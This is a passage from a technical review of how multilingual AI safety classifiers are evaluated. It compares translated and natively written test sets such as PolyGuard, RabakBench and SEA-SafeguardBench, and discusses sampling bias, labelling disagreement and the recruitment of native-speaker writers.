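|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | WildGuardMix, plus 0.43 million real conversations | TowerInstruct for nine languages, NLLB for the rest | Test portion of WildGuardMix | GPT-4o |
| CultureGuard | Aegis 2.0, partly adapted to local cultures | Google Translate | Test portion of the same data | Google Translate |
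| CREST | Aegis 2.0 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and open systems | Six English safety tests, including the test portion of Aegis 2.0 | Probably the same systems |

Training and test text match most closely for CultureGuard, where both went through the same process. PolyGuard used different translators for training and test text, but the same English source and labelling method.

Kumar and colleagues trained three versions of PolyGuard on different data. The table shows the results for the version built on Qwen2.5:

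| Training text | PolyGuardPrompts (F1) | Four other multilingual tests (F1) | Eight sets of harmful text (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations only | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8 |
| Real conversations only | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3 |

Without translated training data, the guard scored 20 points lower on PolyGuardPrompts but no lower elsewhere. A translation style shared by the training data and the benchmark would produce this result, but there are other explanations. The real conversations that remained were fewer, contained more sexual content and less crime and hate, and were labelled by GPT-4o alone. A guard trained only on them would probably have done worse on the English version of PolyGuardPrompts too.

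Kumar and colleagues also tried removing poor translations from the training data. The results were mixed, and the trends differed between the Qwen and Ministral versions. The researchers suggest that training on poor translations may help the Qwen version handle poor text in the tests, which would be an example of errors in the training data matching those in the test data.

### How much of the home advantage comes from translation

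*CultureGuard* tests both its own guard and PolyGuard on both developers' test sets, with results for each language. This makes it possible to check whether a guard's advantage on its own test is larger in translation than in English. The table gives F1 on prompts, with the other eight languages averaged:

| Test set | Language | PolyGuard | CultureGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard's test | English | 86.3 | 86.5 |
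| CultureGuard's test | Other languages | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| PolyGuardPrompts | English | 87.5 | 83.9 |
| PolyGuardPrompts | Other languages | 84.3 | 78.7 |

Each guard scores higher than the other on its own developers' test. The two leads add up to 3.9 points in English and 5.9 points in the other languages, so the advantage is about two thirds as large in English, where nothing was translated. On chatbot replies, the combined lead is larger in English (8.9 points) than in the other languages (6.0). Sharing an English source and a labelling policy with the test therefore seems to matter more than sharing a translator. The estimate is rough, partly because PolyGuard was one of the models used to decide which culturally adapted items to keep in CultureGuard's data.

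Results on native text also count against the idea that translated training data helps only on translated tests, as Artetxe and colleagues found for natural language inference. *CultureGuard* includes an English-trained guard and a "vanilla" guard trained on plain translations of the same English dataset. Both use the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows their recall on the natively written Aya red-teaming prompts, alongside the two finished guards:

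| Guard | English | Arabic | French | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English training data | 81.5% | 27.9% | 57.2% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Translations added | 81.2% | 85.8% | 89.4% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| CultureGuard, final version | 90.2% | 93.7% | 93.5% | 95.2% | 96.6% |
| PolyGuard | 90.8% | 87.7% | 93.0% | 89.4% | 95.9% |

Adding translations raised Arabic recall by 58 points on Aya's native prompts, compared with 43 points on MultiJail's human translations. The prompts differ, but the benefit clearly extended to natively written text. Aya contains no harmless prompts, so some of the gain could come from flagging more prompts of every kind. That cannot explain all of it, because Arabic F1 also rose from 52 to 73 on PolyGuardPrompts, which includes harmless items. Nobody measured false alarms on native harmless text.

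Other results on natively written text are less encouraging. PolyGuard's Qwen version caught 87% of MultiJail's Thai prompts but only 46% of toxic tweets written in Thai. However, insults in tweets are a different kind of harm from dangerous requests, and Google's moderation service caught only 42% of the same tweets.

*CREST* reports an average F1 of 86.3 in English for its larger model and 82.6 to 86.3 in 11 languages absent from its training data, all on machine-translated tests. The same model scored 81.8 on IndicSafe, a set natively written in Indian languages, and 84.9 on an English translation of it. That 3-point gap is within the range of gaps between English and the other languages on the machine-translated tests. The model scored only 56.8 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, another natively written set, which *CREST* interprets as a sign of the limits of machine translation. But an English-only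 guard scored 67.4 on that set, which suggests that the prompts are in English. If so, unfamiliar topics or labels better explain the model's low score.

None of the three papers makes a controlled comparison of translated and native test text, so the size of the shared-translator effect is unknown. Measuring it would require training copies of one model on the same items translated by different systems, then testing every copy on each system's translations and on native text with similar content.

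### Systems that translate their input into English

*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) describes a system that translates messages into English before classifying them. Software first identifies each message's language. English messages go directly to a safety classifier with 3 billion parameters. A translation model translates the rest, and the classifier reads only the translation.

To prepare the translation model, they took about 39,000 English replies from a language model without safeguards and used Google's service to translate them into 132 languages. They then trained mBART-50, an open translation model, to turn a million of Google's translations back into English. For the main test, they also started with English text, taking 500 replies from a language model without safeguards and translating them into the same 132 languages.

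A translated test gives X-Guard, which translates its input into English, an advantage over a classifier that reads the foreign text directly. When an English idiom has been translated word for word into nonsense, translating it back can restore the idiom, while the other classifier has to deal with the nonsense. Natively written text has no English original to recover. The Spanish idiom "Estoy hasta las narices" ("I'm fed up") may be translated as a puzzling remark about noses, whereas a close Spanish translation of "I'm fed up" is translated back as "I'm tired" or something similar.

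Even with this advantage, X-Guard's accuracy was 97.2% in English and 70.4% across the 132 languages. The gap may be larger on natively written text. X-Guard scored higher than Llama Guard 3, which classifies text without translating it, in Hindi (85.0% to 72.8%) but lower in French (70.4% to 87.2%). A poor translation module can evidently cancel the benefit of round-trip translation.

*Translate, then Detect* provides better evidence on how such systems handle native text. It compares classifying comments directly with translating them into English first, using ten toxicity datasets in 17 languages. The researchers accepted only natural text written by people and labeled by human annotators, so by that rule all ten sets are natively written. Eight sets cover one language each (Amharic, Brazilian Portuguese, German, Hebrew, Levantine Arabic, Russian, Thai and Ukrainian). MACD covers five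 Indian languages, and Jigsaw Multilingual covers Spanish, French, Italian and Turkish.

The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. The best translation pipeline beat the best direct classifier in 13 of 16 languages when the direct classifier was trained on a different kind of text from the test data. When a direct classifier was trained on data from the same dataset as the test comments, translation did better in only three of seven languages. Training and test text from the same source can therefore help a classifier even without translation.

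The comparison is somewhat biased towards translation, because the researchers could pick the best result for each language from combinations of four translation systems and several English classifiers. When both pipelines used the same multilingual classifier, translation still gave better results in 12 of 16 languages. The benefit was smaller for languages with poorer translations and less available text, which are the ones that most need help.

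*Translate, then Detect* shows that a translation pipeline can work well on native text. It doesn't show how much a translated test would exaggerate that performance, because none of its test items were originally written in English. None of its classifiers were trained on translations either, so it can't show what happens when a system combines such training with translating its input.

### Why a translated test needs harmless translations

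*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a classifier for prompts in 46 languages, reports a fault that many translated tests would miss. In an early design, the developers translated only the harmful half of the training data, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It gave scores near 1 to harmless sentences such as the Chinese for "the weather is nice today".

The developers fixed this by translating each harmful prompt together with a harmless prompt on the same topic. They also had to limit the number of harmless translations, because an earlier mix with too many had lowered recall on English tests. In the released data, harmful prompts still make up 45% of the English records but only 25% to 36% in the other language groups. Language is therefore still a clue to the label, now in the opposite direction, which could make the classifier slightly too lenient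 outside English.

A test of harmful translations alone rewards the original fault. In this invented example, a classifier flags most Thai text whatever it says:

| | English | Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items flagged | 85% | 95% |
| Harmless items flagged | 5% | 70% |
| F1 with equal numbers of each | 0.89 | 0.72 |

The classifier appears to be 10 points better in Thai when tested only on harmful items, but its F1 is 17 points worse when the test includes harmless ones. Testers who use MultiJail, XSafety or Aya red-teaming cannot detect this problem unless they add harmless items.

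The harmless items must be produced the same way as the harmful ones. If the tester adds native Thai messages to machine-translated harmful prompts, a classifier that associates translated wording with harm can separate the two groups by wording alone. A difference in tone can also let it separate them. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that language models tend to turn slang into polished prose, so its developers told the translator to name the tone of each prompt before translating it, then to preserve that tone.

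Quality checks can also make the harmful and harmless halves of a test set differ. HaloGuard's developers checked whether harmful translations had kept their intent but did not check the harmless ones. That may be reasonable for training, but in a test it could remove difficult wording from the harmful half only. The check was unreliable in some languages. In an Amharic pilot, it rejected 29 of 30 harmful translations that the developers had judged accurate using other checks, including a manual review. They turned it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

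### Whether culturally specific training helps on native prompts

A guard that learned from text composed in the target language should have no special advantage on translations. *SEA-Guard* used a language model to write prompts directly in Southeast Asian languages about 53 kinds of local topic, such as food, festivals and politics. Language models also wrote the replies and assigned the labels. *SEA-Guard* then removed about 13% of the data because a simple word-counting classifier could label it with confidence. Such items teach a guard shortcuts, such as treating commands as harmful and questions as safe. Native speakers reviewed 3,200 samples and rated 80% as high quality, while 8% had both poor writing and wrong labels.

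The 8-billion-parameter SEA-Guard does better than the guards trained on translations on the native prompts in SEA-SafeguardBench. Its AUPRC in the Southeast Asian languages is 98.6 on everyday local topics and 59.0 on requests for content that breaks local taboos. The Ministral version of PolyGuard scores 3.1 and 17.9 points lower, and X-Guard scores lower still.

However, SEA-Guard also beats the same PolyGuard by 14.8 points on SEALS, a Google translation of WildGuardMix, so its advantage is not specific to native text. WildGuardMix is also the English source of PolyGuard's training data. PolyGuard's training covers Thai but not Burmese, Tagalog, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil or Vietnamese, and SEA-Guard's developers chose base models already good at the region's languages. ShieldGemma, a larger guard designed mainly for English, scored 59.4 on the taboo prompts without any such training. To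 isolate the effect of the local training data, someone would have to train the same base model on translations into the same languages.

A natively written test may also favor a classifier whose developers also worked on the test. Some of the same researchers made the classifier SEA-Guard and the benchmark SEA-SafeguardBench, and both use the labels safe, sensitive and harmful. SEA-Guard may therefore have learned a labeling standard close to the benchmark's, which would raise its score even on prompts it had never seen.

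*CultureGuard* tests culturally specific training more cleanly, because it compares guards trained with and without culturally adapted data while keeping the base model and translator the same. Adaptation raised F1 by 1.1 points on the native Aya prompts and by 4.0 points on PolyGuardPrompts, which is not culturally adapted. If the local references had caused the gains, the larger gain should have been on the native prompts. The adapted data may have helped mainly by adding variety.

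### A checklist for matching provenance

1. For both the training and the test text, record the English source, the translator and its version, the source of the labels and any quality filter. If the developers don't disclose their training data, assume that it may include popular English sets such as WildGuardMix and Aegis.
2. Compare the guards in English first. If one guard's lead is no larger in translation, a shared translator is probably not the cause.
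3. Have a system that played no part in the training data translate a sample of the test again. Ask speakers to confirm that the two versions are equally accurate before attributing a difference in scores to translation style.
4. If the guard translates its input, save the English text that its classifier reads. Score the original English, the returned English and translated native messages separately, and count any refusals to translate.
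5. Put harmful and harmless items through the same translator and the same filters, and keep their tone and length similar.
6. Match the training and test provenance deliberately when the guard will meet that kind of text in use, for example in a service that machine-translates its chatbot's replies.
7. To predict performance on what people write themselves, use a test with a different English source and translator, and add native text from a source that the guard's developers did not use.

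## Using harmful text collected from native sources

To measure N, a classifier's performance on native text, a tester needs text written by speakers of the language. Much of it already exists on web pages, in forums and in chatbot logs. Collected text has no translation errors or English-like wording. But harmful items are rare in most collections, and how a tester finds them can distort the result as much as translation does.

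### What collected text offers and what it lacks

People writing to each other online use slang, abbreviations and misspellings, and they often switch languages mid-sentence, which is called code-mixing. Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, includes words from Malay, Tamil and Hokkien, a Chinese language. Translating standard English would rarely produce text like this.

Web pages are the easiest source, because researchers can start from public archives. For *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) collected text in 17 languages from more than 100 million archived documents. One of the archives they used leaves out pages containing any word on a list of obscenities, so in nine of the languages, including Arabic, French and Korean, fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its documents were toxic.

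The harmful prompts were also unevenly spread across topics. The team ran an early version of Llama Guard on the 24,800 English prompts, and it flagged about 8,300, 94% of them for sexual content. It flagged only 60 for criminal planning and 12 for self-harm. A classifier could miss all 72 of those prompts and still have 99% recall on the flagged set.

Forum posts are closer to everyday speech, but they are not requests to a chatbot. An insult in a forum is harmful in itself, while a dangerous request can be polite and contain no offensive words. A classifier can detect one well and the other poorly, as PolyGuard did with Thai prompts and Thai tweets. Forum posts are therefore better for testing a comment filter than for testing a chatbot's guard.

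Chat logs contain real requests. The best-known public collection, WildChat, has a million conversations between users and ChatGPT, but most are in English, so Jain and colleagues had to machine-translate its messages for use in other languages.

Privacy is a problem with both forums and chat logs. Logs can contain medical or family details, and anyone can trace a public post by searching for its exact words, even if the tester has removed the author's name. Rewording the post protects the author but may remove the spelling and phrasing that made it worth collecting. Jain and colleagues mention privacy as an obstacle to including conversations from social media.

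Collected text also has no English counterpart, so a tester cannot compare the two languages pair by pair. Translating the posts into English would create pairs, but the English versions would then be translations.

### How PolygloToxicityPrompts and RTP-LX were made

PolygloToxicityPrompts was designed to test whether language models produce toxic text. Jain and colleagues scored each document with Perspective API and divided the scale from 0 to 1 into four equal bands. For each language, they took 6,250 documents from each band and used the first half of each document as a prompt for the model to continue. This gave 25,000 prompts per language and 425,000 in total.

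In the nine languages with too little toxic text, the team added machine translations of toxic documents. These translations supply about 70,000 prompts, which is 17% of the whole set but about 31% of the prompts in those nine languages. If they all belong to the two most toxic bands, they make up roughly 60% of the prompts in those bands for the nine languages, even though later papers cite the set as native.

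Jain and colleagues argue that a small amount of translated text is not necessarily a problem, because the toxicity scores of the originals and translations had a correlation of 0.725. This correlation shows that more toxic originals tended to have more toxic translations, but it doesn't show that the translations were as toxic as the originals. It would be just as high if every translation had scored lower than its original by the same amount.

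For *RTP-LX*, de Wynter, Watts and colleagues took 1,000 English prompts from an existing set of sentences collected from Reddit. Half were openly toxic, and half were milder prompts whose original continuations were toxic. One professional translator per language adapted the prompts, replacing American references with local ones where possible. The translators also saw the original continuations so they could preserve the intent.

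The amount of localization is unknown because de Wynter and colleagues did not count the changes. Many references, such as those to Donald Trump, needed no replacement. Each language had a single translator, whose habits may affect every item in that language.

For the languages other than English, the team added 50 to 100 prompts on local culture, some from existing datasets in Hebrew, Danish, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese. These prompts had to be hard to translate into English, free of open toxicity such as profanity, and likely to lead to a reply that would offend a native speaker. For example, a neutral question about the role of a monarch could lead to a reply that is sensitive in Thailand. A prompt classifier that marks such a question as safe hasn't clearly made a mistake, because the possible harm is in the reply.

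A list of toxic words matched about 24% of all the toxic prompts in RTP-LX. The rate was 8 percentage points lower for the added prompts than for the adapted ones. The instructions had ruled out profanity, so the difference does not show that native text contains fewer toxic words.

### Does translated text draw out less toxicity?

Jain and colleagues compared their own prompt set with RTP-LX and a machine-translated sample of WildChat. They gave prompts from each to multilingual language models and scored the continuations with Perspective API. Prompts from their own set consistently led to the most toxic continuations.

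Later work often cites this study as evidence that translation makes text less toxic. *LinguaSafe*, by Ning and colleagues, cites it for the claim that translated data elicits significantly less toxicity than native data, and also for the claim that native text is itself more toxic. The study could not have tested the second claim, because Jain and colleagues chose the documents to fill equal bands of toxicity. The original team encouraged the first claim. Ai2, a research institute that took part in the work, says on its *PolygloToxicityPrompts* page that English and translated test sets lead to underestimates of the toxicity that models produce.

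The three sources differ in much more than translation:

| | PolygloToxicityPrompts | RTP-LX | WildChat sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Web documents | Sentences from Reddit | Messages to ChatGPT |
| Text outside English | Mostly native, some machine-translated | Mostly adapted by professional translators | Machine-translated |
| What the model receives | First half of a document, about 400 word pieces on average | Beginning of a sentence | Whole message |
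| Toxicity of the prompts | Equal numbers in four bands | Half openly toxic, half milder | Spread over the same four bands |

Jain and colleagues explain both differences by factors other than translation. They attribute the difference from RTP-LX to their longer prompts. For WildChat, they suggest that training on human preferences has made models more careful with the kind of message users send than with ordinary web text.

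The toxicity of the prompts probably matters too, since it correlated with the toxicity of the continuations at 0.49. RTP-LX and PolygloToxicityPrompts have different mixes of mild and severe prompts, so they could produce different results even if native speakers had written both. Comparing the three sources in English alone would be a useful check. None of the English text is translated, so if PolygloToxicityPrompts also drew more toxicity in English, translation could not be the reason.

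The rise in toxicity scores after translation that *Aya Model* reports points the other way, although a scoring offset may explain some of it.

Even a clean result would not answer the question for safety classifiers, because the study measured what models write, not what classifiers detect. If native text were more openly toxic than translations, classifiers should flag it more easily. N would then be higher than T, and a test using translated text would overstate the language gap. If native text were harmful in subtler ways, the test would understate the gap.

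### RabakBench: native Singlish and its translations

*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces RabakBench, a set of test data for safety classifiers in Singapore. The team started with comments from local web forums. They kept some as they were and used language models to turn others into requests or to write similar statements with the same tone and slang. About a fifth of the items came from a search for classifier mistakes. One language model wrote Singlish messages, a second suggested how to make them harder to classify, and the team kept those that a classifier had misjudged. A person removed any that made no sense or didn't fit local usage.

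The resulting 1,341 Singlish items are only partly native. Their slang and topics come from local forums, but language models wrote many of the sentences.

The team then translated every item into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Ordinary translation systems tend to soften abuse or misread local slang, so language professionals first chose or wrote 20 good translations per language. The team gave GPT-4o mini 10 to 20 of these as examples and told it to keep the rudeness of the original.

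The Malay examples show that plain machine translation can lose colloquial spellings. Only 2 of the 20 final versions were machine-written, mainly because the professionals preferred colloquial spellings to standard ones. In Chinese and Tamil, 9 of the 20 were machine-written.

The table gives F1 for eight of the 13 systems that Chua and colleagues tested.

| Guard model or service | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
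|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| Perspective API | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 |
| DuoGuard (0.5B) | 42.3 | 58.2 | 36.2 | 43.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |

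Chua and colleagues report that WildGuard's F1 fell from 86.1 on standard English tests to 47.3 on RabakBench, and DuoGuard's fell from 74.9 to 45.0. The RabakBench figures are averages over all four languages, and the two classifiers' drops follow different patterns across them. WildGuard scored 78.9 on the Singlish items, only about 7 points below its English result, and most of the remaining drop came from Malay and Tamil. DuoGuard scored only 42.3 on Singlish, so it may struggle with local slang. These comparisons are rough because the English tests contain different shares of harmful items.

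Three of the eight systems (DuoGuard, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard) scored higher, on average, on the translations than on the Singlish originals. Translation may have replaced difficult slang with plainer words, or these guards may flag more text in the other languages. F1 scores can't rule out the second explanation, because 76.6% of the items are harmful and a classifier that flagged everything would score 86.8, higher than any score in the table. Readers would need each guard's false positive rate in each language to tell which guards can distinguish harmful text from harmless text.

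The Tamil results also depend on the quality of the translations. Speakers rated a sample 2.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.8 for Chinese and 4.1 for Malay. Chua and colleagues suggest that the few Tamil raters may have been strict, but also note that Tamil has no direct equivalents for many of the Hokkien and Malay words in Singlish. The translations may therefore have lost some of the harm. Translation errors can't explain the lowest scores, though. An F1 of 2.3 means WildGuard caught only about 1% of the harmful Tamil items, which suggests that it can barely process Tamil.

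None of these comparisons gives N − T, because the native text is in one language and the translations are in others. Measuring it would require Chinese, Malay or Tamil posts that people in Singapore wrote in those languages.

Text from native sources also needs labels that reflect local usage. Chua and colleagues criticize guards for treating a common Singlish exaggeration as a sign of suicide risk. However, they used language models to label the benchmark, and their instructions to those models give a very similar phrase as an example of suicidal thoughts. The benchmark may therefore count the mistake they criticize as a correct answer.

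### When a classifier chooses the test items

Reading millions of posts to find the harmful ones takes a lot of work, so researchers often use a classifier to find them. For the native part of LinguaSafe, Ning and colleagues collected text from forums, social media and existing web datasets, with help from native speakers for culturally specific material. They then filtered it for harmful content with two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge, and grouped similar sentences to remove near-duplicates.

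Human annotators later reviewed how severe the harm was and could correct the label of a harmless post that the guards had flagged. They could not restore harmful posts that the guards had thrown out, so posts that these guards tend to miss are under-represented in the set.

In an invented example, a forum contains 1,000 harmful posts, and a filter model finds half of them. The tester then runs a different guard, which tends to miss the same kinds of slang as the filter.

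| Harmful posts | Number | Flagged by the tested guard | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the filter | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| Discarded by the filter | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

The tester sees only the first row and reports a recall of 90%, when the guard actually catches 60%. In general,

measured recall = share of harmful posts that both models flag / share that the filter flags

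which here is 0.45 / 0.50. If the two models made unrelated mistakes, the guard would flag 60% of the posts in each row and the filter would do no damage. Guards often share training data and base models, however, so they are likely to miss many of the same posts. If the tested guard is the filter itself, at the same threshold, its measured recall is 100%.

The error can reverse the conclusion about whether a translated test is too harsh. Suppose the guard's recall on translated text is 75%. With the measured native recall of 90%, N − T is +15 points, and the translated test seems to overstate the gap. With the true native recall of 60%, N − T is −15 points, and the test understates the gap.

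Filtering can also distort the false positive rate. If the harmless half of the test consists of posts that the filter flagged and people then judged safe, every one of them is a false positive for the filter. A safety classifier similar to the filter will make many of the same mistakes, so its false positive rate will be much higher than on ordinary messages.

RabakBench suggests how much harmful text such a filter might miss. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 52.8 on the Malay translations. Given the share of harmful items, its recall must have been between about 36% and 40% if its precision was no worse than chance. LinguaSafe also includes Malay, but its filter may have missed less harmful text, because Ning and colleagues used a second guard and their web text may contain less slang. They don't specify whether they kept a post if either guard flagged it or only if both did, and requiring both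 would discard more.

LinguaSafe was designed to test chatbots, so this bias does not inflate a published recall figure for a guard. It would inflate recall if someone used the native items to test Llama Guard 3 or a similar model. The bias may still affect the chatbot results, because Ning and colleagues also used guard models, apparently the same two, to judge the replies. A guard that doesn't detect a local harm in Bengali would exclude prompts about it from the test and pass harmful replies that mention it, making chatbots look safer than they are. The published results are divided by language and topic but not by source, so they don't show whether native prompts were harder than translated ones.

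PolygloToxicityPrompts has a similar limitation because Jain and colleagues used Perspective API to choose the documents. Every document in the top band scored at least 0.75, so Perspective API would flag all of them at its recommended threshold of 0.7.

RabakBench has the opposite bias in the items found by searching for guards' mistakes. Chua and colleagues searched with five guards, including AWS Bedrock Guardrails and Llama Guard 3, then tested four of them on the finished set. This puts those four at a disadvantage against guards not used in the search, such as Qwen3Guard. The disadvantage should be greatest in Singlish, because nobody chose the translations for their ability to fool a guard. The search also makes the Singlish items look harder, relative to the translations, than ordinary forum posts would.

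### Sampling without a classifier's blind spots

The simplest way to collect natively written harmful text is to draw posts at random and have native speakers label them all. This works where harmful text is common, such as in a forum with many abusive comments. But in the filtered web archive that Jain and colleagues used, the labelers would have to read more than 10,000 documents in some languages to find one that is toxic.

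Where harmful text is rare, the tester can keep the filter but also label a random sample of what it discards. Suppose a second forum has 100,000 posts, of which the filter keeps 2,000 and discards 98,000, and the guard again catches 60% of the harmful ones:

| | Posts | Labelled by people | Found harmful | Flagged by the guard | Posts each one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 2,000 | 500 | 250 | 225 | 4 |
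| Discarded | 98,000 | 1,960 | 20 | 6 | 50 |

Each labelled post counts as many times as the number of posts it represents, so the estimated recall is

(225 × 4 + 6 × 50) / (250 × 4 + 20 × 50) = 1,200 / 2,000 = 60%

This recovers the correct figure, but with a wide margin of error. With only 20 harmful posts from the discarded pile, the 95% confidence interval for the guard's recall there is 12% to 54%. That puts overall recall between about 51% and 72%, before allowing for uncertainty about how many harmful posts the pile contains. Further labelling should therefore concentrate on the discarded posts.

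Lowering the filter's threshold also helps, because the filter then discards fewer harmful posts and people remove the extra false alarms. Testers can add posts found without a classifier, such as those that users reported or moderators removed. These posts over-represent harms that people notice and report, but they are less likely to leave out the kinds of harm that a guard misses.

Whichever method they use, testers should record how each item entered the set and report results separately for each route. They should also leave out any guard that helped choose the items, or at least mark its score. If items came from a search for guards' mistakes, this applies to the guards the search targeted.

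## Having native speakers write the test

Collected text shows how people write to each other, but it contains few requests to chatbots, and the tester can't control which harms it covers. Testers can solve both problems by paying native speakers to write prompts. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, describes a gradual move from translated safety tests towards more culturally diverse ones, although Mustafa and Wu found that tests written entirely by native speakers are still a minority.

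SEA-SafeguardBench, released in December 2025, is the best-documented example for classifiers. It covers Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, and pairs every item with an English version. Tasawong and colleagues argue that a safety test for the region must be natively written, but native speakers wrote only one of the benchmark's three subsets.

| Subset | How the English text arose | How the local text arose | Who set the labels |
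|---|---|---|---|
| General | Taken from three English safety sets | Google's translation, edited by bilingual annotators | Makers of the English sets |
| In-the-wild | Written by native speakers of the local language | Written by the same people | The writers |
| Content generation | Templates filled in by a language model | Professional translation | Four local annotators |

For the Content generation subset, the team listed 120 things that people should not do in each of the seven countries, such as breaches of religious custom. A language model turned these into requests for articles, posts or instructions. The topics are local, but the model first wrote the requests in English, so this subset can't be used to test how classifiers handle native wording.

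### Recruiting and screening writers

Tasawong and colleagues hired 50 annotators: 15 for Thai, 9 for Indonesian, 6 each for Burmese, Malay and Tamil, 5 for Vietnamese and 3 for Tagalog. All were undergraduate or master's students at a leading university in the region. Each did a trial of 10 items, which the team checked by hand, and only those who passed could continue. The team paid 18 US dollars an hour, including to people who failed the trial. It found no qualified annotators for Brunei, Cambodia, Laos or East Timor, so the test leaves those countries out.

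Students at a leading university are easy to recruit but don't represent everyone who uses a chatbot. The students who wrote these prompts had also passed an English test for admission, and they needed good English to write both versions of each prompt. People who study in English may write their own language in a more standard or English-influenced way than other speakers. A tester who wants ordinary usage should also recruit older people and people who know little English, and have someone else write the English versions.

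The reliability of a test depends on the number of writers as well as the number of prompts. The In-the-wild subset has between 210 and 240 harmful prompts in each local language. If a classifier catches 60% of 210 prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points. That calculation treats the prompts as independent, but at most three people wrote all the Tagalog ones. A classifier that does poorly on one person's style could miss many of them. Recording who wrote each prompt lets the tester check for this.

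Screening can also test knowledge of the country. For XL-SafetyBench, Choi and colleagues required annotators to have a degree, relevant expertise and at least 15 years of residence in the country. The residence requirement rules out people who speak the language but have lost touch with current slang and scams.

Writing harmful prompts can be distressing. Azime and colleagues had a language model write AfriGuard's prompts partly to limit people's repeated exposure to them, though this meant giving up native wording. Their annotators still had to read the prompts, so the team gave them safety training, extra time, optional breaks and access to support. Writers need at least as much protection, and Tasawong and colleagues let their writers opt out.

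### The brief and the paired prompts

Writers for the In-the-wild subset first came up with 1,338 topics specific to their countries. A topic could be a piece of local knowledge (a festival, a food, a law), a norm or taboo, a belief, a politically sensitive issue, or relations between groups. For each topic, the writer then wrote a safe prompt and a harmful one, in English and in the local language.

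Pairing each harmful prompt with a safe one on the same topic stops a classifier from scoring well just by recognizing topics. If it flags every prompt that mentions a certain ethnic group, it catches the harmful prompt in each pair but also wrongly flags the safe one.

The brief defined harm with a list of 15 categories. Thirteen of them are among the 14 that Llama Guard 3 uses, and the other two are taboo and misinformation. Writers who work through such a list will mostly produce examples of harms that Llama Guard 3 was trained to recognize, with local details added. Asking writers what people in their country misuse chatbots for, and sorting the answers into categories afterwards, would be fairer to other classifiers and more likely to uncover unfamiliar harms.

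The language a writer starts in also matters, and the instructions for SEA-SafeguardBench don't specify it. Someone who writes the English prompt first and then the Thai one is translating, even without software. For the Aya red-teaming set, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, had writers name their language and dialect, write the prompt, and only then translate it into English. The writers gave one translation that conveyed the message and added a more literal one where the two differed. They could not use Google Translate for either. The instructions set no rules on length or tone, but asked for varied wording and no borrowed text.

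Converting natively written text can remove some of its native features. The Hindi writers for Aya used Latin letters, as many people do online, but Aakanksha and colleagues used Google Translate to convert the prompts to Devanagari script for their experiments. Testing a classifier on the converted prompts doesn't show how well it handles the writers' original spelling.

### Labels and disagreement

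The people who wrote the In-the-wild prompts also decided which ones were harmful, since the brief asked for one harmful and one harmless prompt. A writer may misjudge what other people in the country would accept, so it is safer to have several local people label the prompts without knowing what the writer intended.

Tasawong and colleagues had four people label each prompt and each reply in the Content generation subset as safe, sensitive or harmful. "Sensitive" meant that the text might upset some people in the country without hurting anyone. Each item received the majority label, or "sensitive" if there was no clear majority. The annotators mostly agreed on safe and harmful items but often disagreed on sensitive ones. They agreed less on replies than on prompts.

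A prompt is labelled sensitive if three of the four annotators call it sensitive, but also if two call it safe and two call it harmful. A classifier operator might want a human to review the first kind of prompt, whereas for the second, someone has to decide whose standard applies. Publishing the individual votes would let users of the test separate the two.

Tasawong and colleagues give criticism of Thailand's royal family as an example of a case that split the annotators. They say that insulting the family has legal consequences, while criticizing it is not illegal but strikes some people as inappropriate. The annotators may have been answering different questions, such as whether a prompt could get its author into legal trouble, whether it is disrespectful, or whether a chatbot should help with it. Asking them about legality, offence and harm separately would show how much of the disagreement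 is about values.

Adding annotators can help measure such a disagreement but can't settle it. A test that labels the criticism harmful rewards classifiers that block political speech, while a test that labels it safe penalizes classifiers that follow a norm held by part of the population. The choice of label can also affect the language gap if classifiers flag such prompts more often in Thai than in English. Testers should report results under both labels.

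Local majorities can also judge requests differently than outsiders expect. Llama Guard 3 flagged a request for a newsletter saying that people may touch Buddhist monks without permission, but annotators for Myanmar labelled it safe. They labelled as harmful a request for a blog post saying that criticizing Buddhism is acceptable, which Llama Guard 3 passed. A tester who copied labels from a general English policy would probably have marked the blog post as safe.

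### How classifiers performed on the native prompts

Tasawong and colleagues tested more than 20 systems, including dedicated classifiers, commercial services and general language models told to act as classifiers. The table shows average AUPRC on prompts and the average drop they report from English to the local languages.

| Subset | Share of harmful prompts | English | Local languages | Drop |
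|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 58% | 87 | 82 | 5.7 |
| In-the-wild | 50% | 94 | 88 | 6.1 |
| Content generation | 22% | 51 | 45 | 5.4 |

The average drop is almost the same for edited translations (General) and native prompts (In-the-wild), which might suggest that translation makes little difference. But the averages conceal opposite results for individual classifiers:

| Classifier | Gap on General | Gap on In-the-wild |
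|---|---|---|
| X-Guard | 3.3 | 10.9 |
| Google Model Armor | 6.6 | 11.0 |
| LionGuard-2 | 12.9 | 17.3 |
| LakeraGuard | 9.8 | 12.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 9.7 | 8.9 |
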